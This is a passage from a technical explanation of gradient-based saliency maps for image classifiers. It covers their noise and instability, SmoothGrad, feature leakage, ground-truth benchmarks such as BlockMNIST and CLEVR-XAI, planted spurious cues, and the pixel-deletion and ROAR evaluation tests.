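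A gradient depends only on the image and the network's current weights, so two networks with identical weights give identical maps however they were trained. The network might have classified the faint 8 as a 3 because the training set contained few faint 8s, because somebody labelled several of them as 3s, or because training stopped too early. To test the first explanation, one could add faint 8s to the training set, retrain the network from scratch and see whether it still makes the mistake.

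## Noise, jumps and flat regions in the gradient

Two scans of the same handwritten 8 never have exactly the same pixel values, so it matters how much a gradient map changes when the image changes slightly. In the four-pixel network, lowering d from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the score for 3 only from 1.5 to 1.6. But it also switches h2 off, which changes the map for 3 from (2, 2, −2, −1) to (2, 2, 0, 0) and the margin map to (1, 1, 0, 0). The left side of the 8 still affects the network's output, even though both maps are now zero there. h2 switches back on once c rises above 0.025, and the network classifies the image as an 8 once c rises above 0.125.

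The map changes all at once as d passes 0.1, although the score for 3 differs by only 0.001 between d = 0.101 and d = 0.099.

### Nearly identical images, different maps

Montavon and colleagues illustrate such jumps with the function max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. Its squared map is (1, 0) when x₁ is larger and (0, 1) when x₂ is larger. The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) therefore give the same output but opposite maps. Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input. For these two inputs the ratio is 2/0.014, or about 141, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach the line where x₁ = x₂.

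They also moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across the input of a convolutional network trained on MNIST. At each position they added up the map's values in each quarter of the image. The network's output for "2" varied relatively little, but the totals for the squared map changed a lot. Flicker between neighbouring pixels can't fully explain these changes, since each total covers a quarter of the image. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation changed much more smoothly in the same test. Changing smoothly doesn't make a map correct, though, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly continuous.

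In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues gradually added one sample of very faint random noise to a photograph and plotted one pixel's three colour derivatives as fractions of the largest derivative in the map. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, even though the final image looked the same as the original to a person and the network classified the image correctly at every step. This is one pixel in one photograph, but larger experiments found similar instability.

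Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They shifted every pixel value up or down at random by the same small amount. At a shift of 8, the original and altered images shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels, both for the plain gradient and for two related methods. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so the random shifts mostly rearranged bright pixels locally.

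Deliberate changes to the image distorted the map more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes that would move the map's bright area as far as possible without changing the predicted class. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. The search needs the gradient of the map, which is zero in a ReLU network, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation for the search. The resulting images also distorted the original network's maps.

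The much smaller CIFAR-10 images were more robust, and Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of pixels. MNIST digits are smaller still, so their maps may be steadier than those of large photographs. None of these experiments used misclassified images.

### Shattered gradients

Depth makes the problem worse, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, and the plot looked like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

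They explain this by counting paths through the network. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for each of two inputs, and a quarter are active for both. A path through L layers is then active for a given input with probability 1/2^L and for both with probability 1/4^L. The two inputs therefore share only 1/2^L of their active paths, and the correlation between their gradients is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

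Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline considerably. With suitable rescaling, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network, compared with almost zero without skip connections.

This result is of limited use in explaining saliency maps. Two nearly identical images share far more than a quarter of their active units, so the formula overestimates the difference between their gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues also analysed networks at the start of training and expected shattering to decrease during training. The noise in a trained network's map may have the same cause, but their theorem does not prove this.

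Whether the gradient jumps suddenly also depends on the activation function. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions as the norm in modern designs. With these, the gradient changes continuously, though it can still change quickly.

### Flat regions

A derivative can also be zero for a feature that decides the class. Baehrens and colleagues give an example with three clusters of points side by side, in which the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to another. Only the horizontal position matters for the classification. But the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so moving slightly left or right from there barely changes it. The gradient at that point is zero in both directions, which makes the horizontal position look as irrelevant as the vertical one.

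They suggest using second derivatives at such a point. These form the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the function curves. Its leading eigenvector gives the direction of strongest curvature, which is horizontal in the example. The Hessian doesn't distinguish left from right, which is correct because the other class lies on both sides.

The remedy fails where the function is flat across a whole region, because the second derivatives are zero there too. It also fails for the class scores of a ReLU network, which have no curvature except where a unit switches on or off. Baehrens and colleagues also suggest explaining a smoother approximation of the classifier, built from wider Parzen windows. In their tests, narrow windows matched the classifier most closely but gave zero gradients deep inside each class. Wider windows gave useful directions, but windows that were too wide gave some wrong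 directions.

A plateau is usually called saturation when a feature has already reached it, as with the heavily inked stroke described earlier. Pixel c shows the opposite case when d is 0.05. The map is flat there because there is too little ink to activate h2, so the network has not detected the feature. A detector that misses a faint stroke can therefore cause the misclassification and also remove that stroke from the map.

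### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the average of the maps for noisy copies of the image, smooths out jumps in the gradient. As a formula, it is:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_k)

M_c is the signed map for class c, n is the number of copies, and each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. On ImageNet, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between producing a clean map and keeping the structure of the original image, though the best level varied between images. Baehrens and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2009, which averaged the gradients in a small box around a point to reduce the effect of outliers.

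For the four-pixel network, the average over very many copies can be calculated directly. With σ = 0.1, and letting the noise push pixels outside the range from 0 to 1, h2 is active in about 67% of copies when d is 0.2 and about 41% when d is 0.05:

| Image | Plain gradient of S_3 | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | (2, 2, −2, −1) | (2, 2, −1.35, −0.67) |
| d = 0.05 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −0.82, −0.41) |

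The jump becomes a gradual change, and c stays visible in both maps. Averaging can reveal what surrounds a flat region only if some noisy copies land outside the region.

Adding noise to a misclassified image can also make the network classify it correctly. At d = 0.2, the four-pixel network correctly classifies about a third of the noisy copies as 8. Code that picks the highest-scoring class separately for each copy would average maps for 3 with maps for 8. To avoid this, the program should choose the class once, from the original image. Even then, the average includes maps from copies that the network classifies correctly.

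*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that signed SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the network's average score over noisy copies of the image. It is therefore a correct sensitivity map for the smoothed model, but not for the network that made the mistake. If the program takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the exact gradient of the smoothed model.

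### Whether the noise means anything

The noise in a gradient map may appear because the derivative is a flawed measure of importance, since the slope at one exact point is a poor guide to how the output responds to a visible change. Or the map may be accurate, and scattered pixels may really affect the network's output in ways that make no sense to a person. Smilkov and colleagues raised both possibilities and noted that nobody could tell in advance which was right. They suspected that much of the noise came from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives.

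SmoothGrad's cleaner pictures fit that suspicion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) likewise says smoothing methods suggest that local averages may be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to filter out what it treats as unstable fluctuations. But averaging would also remove fine detail that the network uses, so a cleaner picture doesn't show that the lost detail was meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and acknowledged that the improvement might have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

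Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) also argue that noisy maps reflect a network's reliance on fine detail. They split each map into coarse and fine patterns and calculated its expected frequency, an average that is higher for grainier maps. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in how smooth their ReLUs were. On Imagenette, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with smoothed ones. Averaging with SmoothGrad on the ordinary network reduced the noise less, lowering the value to 0.286.

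They also report an "explanation gap" between SmoothGrad and the original network, estimated from the change in expected frequency. It was 0.104 for the ordinary network and 0.005 for the smoothed one. This can't settle the dispute, because the gap is measured against the plain gradient. The plain map therefore always has a gap of zero, and any smoothing that changes its expected frequency counts as a loss of faithfulness.

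### Training for cleaner maps

Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made the maps less noisy, both on MNIST and on photographs. Combining noisy training with SmoothGrad produced the clearest maps.

Adversarial training goes further by using the most harmful small changes it can find. For each training image, an attack repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the total change within a fixed limit, and the network then learns from the altered image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares networks trained with and without these altered images on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. It measures the sparsity of the saliency maps with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels are equally bright and approaches 1 when a few hold nearly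 all the brightness.

| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
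| ImageNette | adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks produced sparser maps that changed less when random noise was added to the image. But these maps had higher output instability, which is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores. This may be partly because the ratio can rise even when the map is steadier, if training makes the scores move less. Adding a blurring step inside the network lowered the ratio on Fashion-MNIST to 11.77, still above that of the ordinary network.

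These results suggest that the noise reflects the network's own behaviour, because only the training changed, not the method of drawing the map. The accuracy under attack is even stronger evidence. The attack follows the gradient of the loss and overturned most of the ordinary networks' correct answers, so the sensitivities it exploits are unlikely to be meaningless.

Still, no pen or scanner changes hundreds of pixels in exactly the most harmful directions. The scattered sensitivities in the map of a faint 8 can be real and still not explain why the network classified it as a 3. A local average of the gradient may well predict the network's response to a stroke-sized edit better than the gradient at one point. Retraining the network would probably give a cleaner map, but that map would describe a different network, which might not misclassify the 8 at all.

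## Experiments in which the relevant pixels are known

When a network misclassifies an ordinary image of an 8, nobody knows which pixels it used, so there is nothing to check the saliency map against. Some researchers therefore build images in which only certain pixels can help with the task. They train a network on these images and check whether its maps are bright at those pixels.

In these experiments, the experimenter knows which pixels carry information about the class, but not which ones the network uses. If two parts of an image each reveal the class, the network may rely on only one of them. It may also respond to pixels that carry no information, because nothing in training made it ignore them. A map that differs from the experimenter's expectations could therefore still describe the network correctly. To find out, the experimenter has to test the network as well, for example by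 changing the supposedly irrelevant pixels and running it again.

### A digit beside a meaningless pattern

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a data set called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One, the signal block, contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the image's class. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals, whatever the class. The digit is at the top in about half the images.

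Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on these images, each with and without adversarial training. The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. The researchers then plotted the gradient magnitudes of the predicted class's score.

With ordinary training, the maps highlighted both the digit and the null block, but with adversarial training they highlighted only the digit. Counting how many of each map's brightest pixels fell in the null block confirmed the difference. The results were similar for 2s against 4s, 3s against 7s, and all ten digits.

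To check that the networks did not need the null block, Shah and colleagues set all its pixels to zero, and almost every prediction stayed the same. This answers much of the objection, but the networks almost never made mistakes, so their scores for the two classes were probably far apart, and the null block could have shifted the scores without changing the prediction. The same shift might change the prediction for an image near the boundary between two classes. A stricter check would compare the margin between the scores before and after zeroing the block.

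### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues explain the bright null blocks by what they call feature leakage. A map leaks when it highlights not only where the informative feature is in this image, but also where it is in other images. The explanation has four steps:

1. The digit is at the top in some training images and at the bottom in others.
2. The network therefore has to respond to digit strokes in both places.
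3. When the digit is at the bottom, the network can still be sensitive to strokes at the top, so adding ink there would change the score.
4. The gradient measures this sensitivity, so the top block is bright even though it contains no digit.

A further test used BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The null block contained the same pattern as before, but the maps of ordinary networks now highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The pattern itself therefore can't have made the null block bright in the earlier experiment.

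Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top learned to recognise digits only at the top of the image, as the explanation requires. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, the networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing. This happened even though a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image and so might be expected to respond to a digit anywhere.

A simplified version of the data shows the mathematics. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other nine are 0. Shah and colleagues studied an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They proved that one of the classifiers separating the two classes as widely as possible has equally large gradients at the first five inputs and zero gradients at the last five. In their proof, this classifier depends only on the sum

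s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If x₃ is 1 and the other four inputs are 0, the sum is 1, which gives the right class, and all of it comes from x₃. But all five inputs have the same weight in the sum, so the gradient is the same for each.

Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem predicts after ordinary training. After adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per input, the gradient clearly marked the one input that carried the signal. The simple sum no longer works because an attack can lower each of the five inputs by 0.35, which takes the sum from 1 to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 and reverses the answer. A network that ignores any input between −0.35 and 0.35 would still answer correctly under this attack, and its gradient would be zero at the four inputs that are 0.

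Shah and colleagues also considered whether the maps might retain randomness from the start of training. This is unlikely, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated on four collections of ordinary images.

The derivative is correct even when leakage occurs. In the example with ten inputs, changing x₁ from 0 to −2 would reverse the answer. Shah and colleagues accept that it seems natural, in hindsight, for a gradient to reflect such possible changes, but they worry that someone could see a bright null block and conclude that its pattern mattered to the prediction. Multiplying each derivative by its input would prevent this in the simplified data, where the other four inputs are 0, but not in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains ink. Shah and colleagues found leakage in integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and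 maps made by covering patches of the image.

When a network misreads an 8, a bright patch of the saliency map over a blank part of the image may therefore mark a place where digits in other images have a stroke, even if that part didn't affect this answer. Leakage may be weaker for ordinary MNIST digits than for BlockMNIST because the MNIST digits are all centred, although their strokes still vary in position with slant and size. The experiment can't show how often leakage misleads people about errors, since networks with 99.99% accuracy make very few.

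### Data built from logical rules

In BlockMNIST, only one block is informative. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) use simpler data to study what happens when several inputs carry the same information. Logical rules such as AND and OR determine the class, and some extra inputs have no effect on it. These serve as a baseline, because a score of zero does not reliably mean "irrelevant" for every method.

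Suppose the rule is OR and both inputs are 1. Either input alone determines the class, so a network might use one or both. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore distinguish the smallest sets of inputs that determine the class from the full set of inputs that carry information about it. They accept a map that matches any one of the smallest sets, but an irrelevant input should not outrank the inputs in that set. This partly answers the objection, since it allows for different ways of reaching the same answer.

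No method they tested captured all the needed information in every case. In their earlier experiments, many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly.

For the plain gradient, two tiny networks are enough to show the difficulty. Both also receive an irrelevant input x₃, which they ignore:

- OR: S = 1 − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x₁ − x₂)
- AND: S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

| x₁, x₂ | OR score | Gradient (x₁, x₂, x₃) | AND score | Gradient (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
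|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 2, 0) |

In four of the six cases, the gradient gives the relevant inputs the same value as the irrelevant one. The AND network with inputs 1 and 0 is also in a flat region. Changing x₂ from 0 to 1 would change the answer, but the derivative there is zero.

The rule alone doesn't determine the correct map, either. The network S = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) also computes OR for all four combinations of 0 and 1. When both inputs are 1, its gradient is (−1, −1, 0), while the other network's is (0, 0, 0). Each gradient is correct for its own network, even though the two networks have the same output for every example in the data.

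### Questions about coloured shapes

Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested maps on more realistic images and later expanded the work into the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. A network receives a computer-generated picture of coloured shapes and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For the simple questions, one object determines the answer, and the program that draws the picture records which pixels that object covers. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about 10,000 pictures with three to ten objects each. The network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

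Osman and colleagues scored the maps on mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total brightness that falls on the relevant object. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The average object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a map of random noise would score about 0.03 on either measure.

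Squaring the absolute map can change its mass accuracy but not its rank accuracy, because the pixels stay in the same order. Suppose pixels a, b and c were the relevant ones in the four-pixel network. The absolute map, (2, 2, 2, 1), has a rank accuracy of 1 and a mass accuracy of 6/7, or 0.86. Squaring the values raises the mass accuracy to 12/13, or 0.92, and squaring them again raises it to 48/49, or 0.98, without adding any information about the network. If the brightest pixel were outside the object, squaring would usually lower the mass accuracy.

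For each method and measure, Osman and colleagues tried several variants and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best result. These are the results for the gradient on correctly answered questions:

| Measure | Best version | Combining the colours | Mean score | Place among 11 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | squared gradient | sum of squares | 0.49 | 8th |
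| Rank accuracy | plain gradient | largest magnitude | 0.34 | 8th |

These two scores measure different things, so they can't show whether squaring helped. But if a map takes the largest magnitude across the colour channels, squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the squared gradient must also have a rank accuracy of 0.34 under that rule, apart from rounding.

The version with the best mass accuracy (0.49) is more extreme than the ordinary squared map. It squares each derivative, then squares the results again when combining the colours, so each pixel's value is a sum of fourth powers. The ordinary squared map was also tested, so its mass accuracy was at most 0.49.

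Several other methods did much better:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

All these scores are somewhat inflated, because Osman and colleagues used the known objects to choose the settings, which someone explaining a real error can't do. This is clearest for SmoothGrad, which did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 5%. With at most 100 copies and noise of 10% or more, which is closer to what its inventors recommend, it would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and done little better than the plain gradient.

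The gradient's mass accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so some maps lay almost entirely on the object and others almost entirely off it. For objects that covered more than 1,000 pixels, the average rose to 0.82. When Osman and colleagues counted all the objects in a picture as relevant, the average was still only 0.66, so about a third of the brightness fell on the plain grey background.

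The network may have used some of those background pixels. For example, an object's shadow could help it identify a shape, and Osman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count shadows as relevant. So they looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The gradient's mass accuracy was again 0.49, so clues about shape in the surroundings can't explain the low score.

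Feature leakage might explain this result, though nobody tested that here. The objects change position from picture to picture, as the digits do in BlockMNIST, so the network has to respond to objects almost anywhere. Adding a second ball to an empty part of the scene could therefore change the network's answer. The gradient may reflect this real sensitivity to the background, even though the background did not help produce the original answer.

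### When the answer about the shapes is wrong

Osman and colleagues left wrong answers out of their scores, because the network may have used the wrong object. They did publish maps for three of them, all questions about colour that the network had answered wrongly with high confidence. The last two columns give the share of each map's brightness on the object that the question was about:

| Object in the question | True colour | Network's answer | Gradient | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
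|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber ball | yellow | brown | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small shiny thing | red | brown | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Small shiny block | purple | blue | 0.94 | 0.37 |

All eleven methods assign almost no relevance to the yellow ball. Osman and colleagues conclude that the network used a small brown cylinder instead, which would explain why it answered "brown".

In the other two cases the methods disagree. Osman and colleagues think the network found the small red object but mistook its colour for brown. Layer-wise relevance propagation supports this, but someone with only the gradient map would conclude that the network had used another part of the picture. In the case of the purple block, they think the network used a large blue cube, but nearly all the brightness in the gradient map is on the purple block, which suggests that the network used that block instead.

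Nobody knows which reading is right, because the program records which object the question is about but not which object the network used when it got the answer wrong. The benchmark's average scores favor layer-wise relevance propagation, but those averages come from correct answers. One could test the reading of the third picture by repainting the blue cube green and asking the question again. If the answer changed to "green", the network was probably using the cube.

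### Planted cues

A network can also learn to rely on something that has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's label on its X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in hand X-rays used to estimate the age of a child's bones, in knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs. In each experiment they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and trained a network on the altered images.

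They answered the objection about what the network uses by measuring its reliance on the cue with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the network didn't assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that class. They treated a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. Adding the cue is the same kind of edit as darkening a stroke on a misread digit, repeated over many images.

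To compare maps, they used a measure of visual similarity called SSIM. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for two random ones. They consider values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the plain gradient and the tag, the average similarities were:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
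| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Both networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Both networks on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row shows that the gradient partly succeeds when the tag is in the image and the user knows to look for it. In the second row, however, the maps of normal networks also resembled the ideal map, although those networks hardly responded to the tag. For the dogs, the normal network's maps matched the ideal map even better than those of the network that relied on the tag. A bright tag in the map is therefore poor evidence that the tag affected the network's answer.

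The last row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and only sees images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem in this case. The two networks' maps are only weakly similar, but two separately trained networks might differ this much without any planted cue. In practice, the user also has only one network, so they can't make this comparison. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods they tested revealed it reliably.

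Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. The medians were the same when the researchers told participants about possible cues. The maps may have made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. The study did not test plain gradients.

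*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a more optimistic view, that some explanations may be able to reveal cues the user doesn't know about. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on such cues.

Another approach is to combine the maps of many images. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a single map may not reveal a shortcut even when the network uses it consistently. They put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They divided each picture into named parts and averaged the map values for each part across all the pictures. The watermark averaged 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. They illustrate this experiment with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, so it isn't direct evidence about gradients.

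An average over many images doesn't explain a particular mistake. Suppose the network labels an unwatermarked photograph of a zebra as a horse. The missing watermark may be the reason, but nothing in the photograph would show the user that. Pasting a watermark into the corner and running the network again would test this directly.

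## Tests that remove pixels or scramble the network

Ordinary photographs and handwritten digits, unlike images with planted tags or coloured shapes, have no known answer to check a saliency map against, so researchers test the maps indirectly. They alter the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how the network's output responds, or they alter the network and see whether the map changes.

### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

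The simplest removal test is pixel-flipping, which Montavon and colleagues describe as a loop:

1. Record the class score.
2. Remove the pixel or patch with the highest value in the map, for example by setting it to black.
3. Repeat until nothing is left, then plot the recorded scores.

If the map has found the pixels that support the score, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small.

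Samek, Binder and colleagues ran a version of this test on photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares with random values, one after another. This altered 15.7% of the image. They then averaged the drop in the score over all the steps and all the images:

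AOPC = average over images of (1/(L+1)) · Σ (f(x₀) − f(x_k)), for k from 0 to L

Here f is the class score, x₀ is the original photograph, x_k is the photograph after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. A larger value is a better score for the map.

The experiment used 5,040 images from each of three collections to compare gradient magnitudes, the deconvolutional network, layer-wise relevance propagation and a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation caused the largest drop on all three collections, followed by the deconvolutional network. Two of the collections, MIT Places and SUN397, contain scenes and were classified by the same network, which was trained on MIT Places. The gradient beat the random order on MIT Places, at least for the first squares, but did worse than the random order on SUN397.

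Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs lie outside the range of the network's training images, where training has not properly shaped its gradients. If so, the result is discouraging for anyone studying errors, because networks often fail on images unlike their training data. But the test did not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers computed each map for the predicted label, so for a misclassified photograph the curve shows how quickly the wrong class's score falls.

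The mismatch between the test and the gradient may also matter. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient gives one specific direction in which to change the image, while the test is meant to find regions where any kind of change destroys the prediction.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the procedure on an MNIST digit by blackening 4-by-4-pixel patches. The score fell faster with deep Taylor decomposition, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, than with the squared gradient or gradient times input. This single example is little evidence of how often the squared gradient does worse.

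### Deletion cannot find a missing stroke

Because blank MNIST paper is already black, a map that marks a missing stroke will do badly in this test even if it is right. The four-pixel network shows how badly. Its squared margin map is (1, 1, 64, 16), so the test deletes c and d first. Multiplying the signed margin map by the pixel values gives (1, 0.8, 0, −0.8), so the test deletes a first. The margin between 3 and 8 then develops as follows:

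| Pixels deleted | Squared margin map (order c, d, a, b) | Margin map times input (order a, b, c, d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The average margin is 0.32 for the squared map and −0.16 for the product, so the squared map clearly does worse on this test. But c is the pixel that needs the least added ink to correct the answer. If the test filled pixels with ink instead of erasing them, the squared map's first step would lower the margin from 0.4 to −7.6. The product's first step would change nothing, because a is already fully inked.

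A poor deletion score on digits is weak evidence against using a gradient map to look for missing ink. A good score shows that the highlighted ink supported the predicted class, which is useful when an extra stroke or a speck is the suspected cause of the misclassification.

### Removing and retraining

A photograph with a hundred squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training set. If the score drops sharply, the network may have lost important evidence or may just be reacting to the strange squares. Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered image as natural as possible.

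Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this problem in 2018 by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds on this result. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image using a saliency map from the original network, replaces the highest-ranked fraction with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new networks indicates a better map. They ran the test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food 101 (dishes), training five networks for each setting.

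They also tried the reverse, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels. Removing the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom tenth, so both experiments fit in one table of accuracies after retraining:

| Pixels that remain | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| A random tenth | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Lowest tenth, edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
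| Lowest tenth, plain gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Highest tenth, plain gradient | 67.6% | 57.5% | 78.8% |
| Lowest tenth, SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Highest tenth, SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Lowest tenth, VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

On the ROAR test, the plain gradient does worse than a random ranking of pixels. Removing its highest-ranked pixels leaves retrained networks more accurate than removing random pixels does. SmoothGrad does no better, with retrained networks reaching 65.0% accuracy on Birdsnap and 83.1% on Food 101. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do far better than all three.

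This result depends on the sign of the derivatives, although people often cite it as proof that gradient maps are useless. Hooker and colleagues explain that squaring makes the ranking depend only on magnitude, which implies that the unsquared rankings were signed. If so, the lowest tenth contains the pixels with the most negative derivatives, not the least important pixels. The table fits this reading, since the highest and lowest tenths of the gradient's ranking are almost equally informative, and both are more informative than a random tenth on all three collections.

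Squaring a single map improved it just enough to put it slightly ahead of the random ranking, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that magnitude may matter more than direction. An absolute or squared map is therefore only slightly better than a random ranking.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have done much better than the other methods partly because of the shape of the regions they removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing scattered pixels loses little of it. The results of keeping only the highest-ranked tenth of pixels support this explanation. If SmoothGrad-Squared simply identified the most informative pixels, keeping its top tenth should have given the highest accuracy, but keeping the plain gradient's top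 tenth gave higher accuracy on every collection. However, most methods scored within a narrow range in the keeping experiment, and Hooker and colleagues considered it less able than the removal experiment to distinguish between methods.

### What retraining changes about the question

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map marks exactly the ink of every digit and the test replaces that ink with a uniform grey, each 8 contains a grey hole in the shape of an 8. The new network can learn to recognise digits from these holes, so its accuracy stays high and a perfect map looks useless. In ROAR, the shape of a hole can also reveal how the original network classified the image, because that network produced the map. Training a network on images with every remaining pixel painted one colour would show how much information the holes carry.

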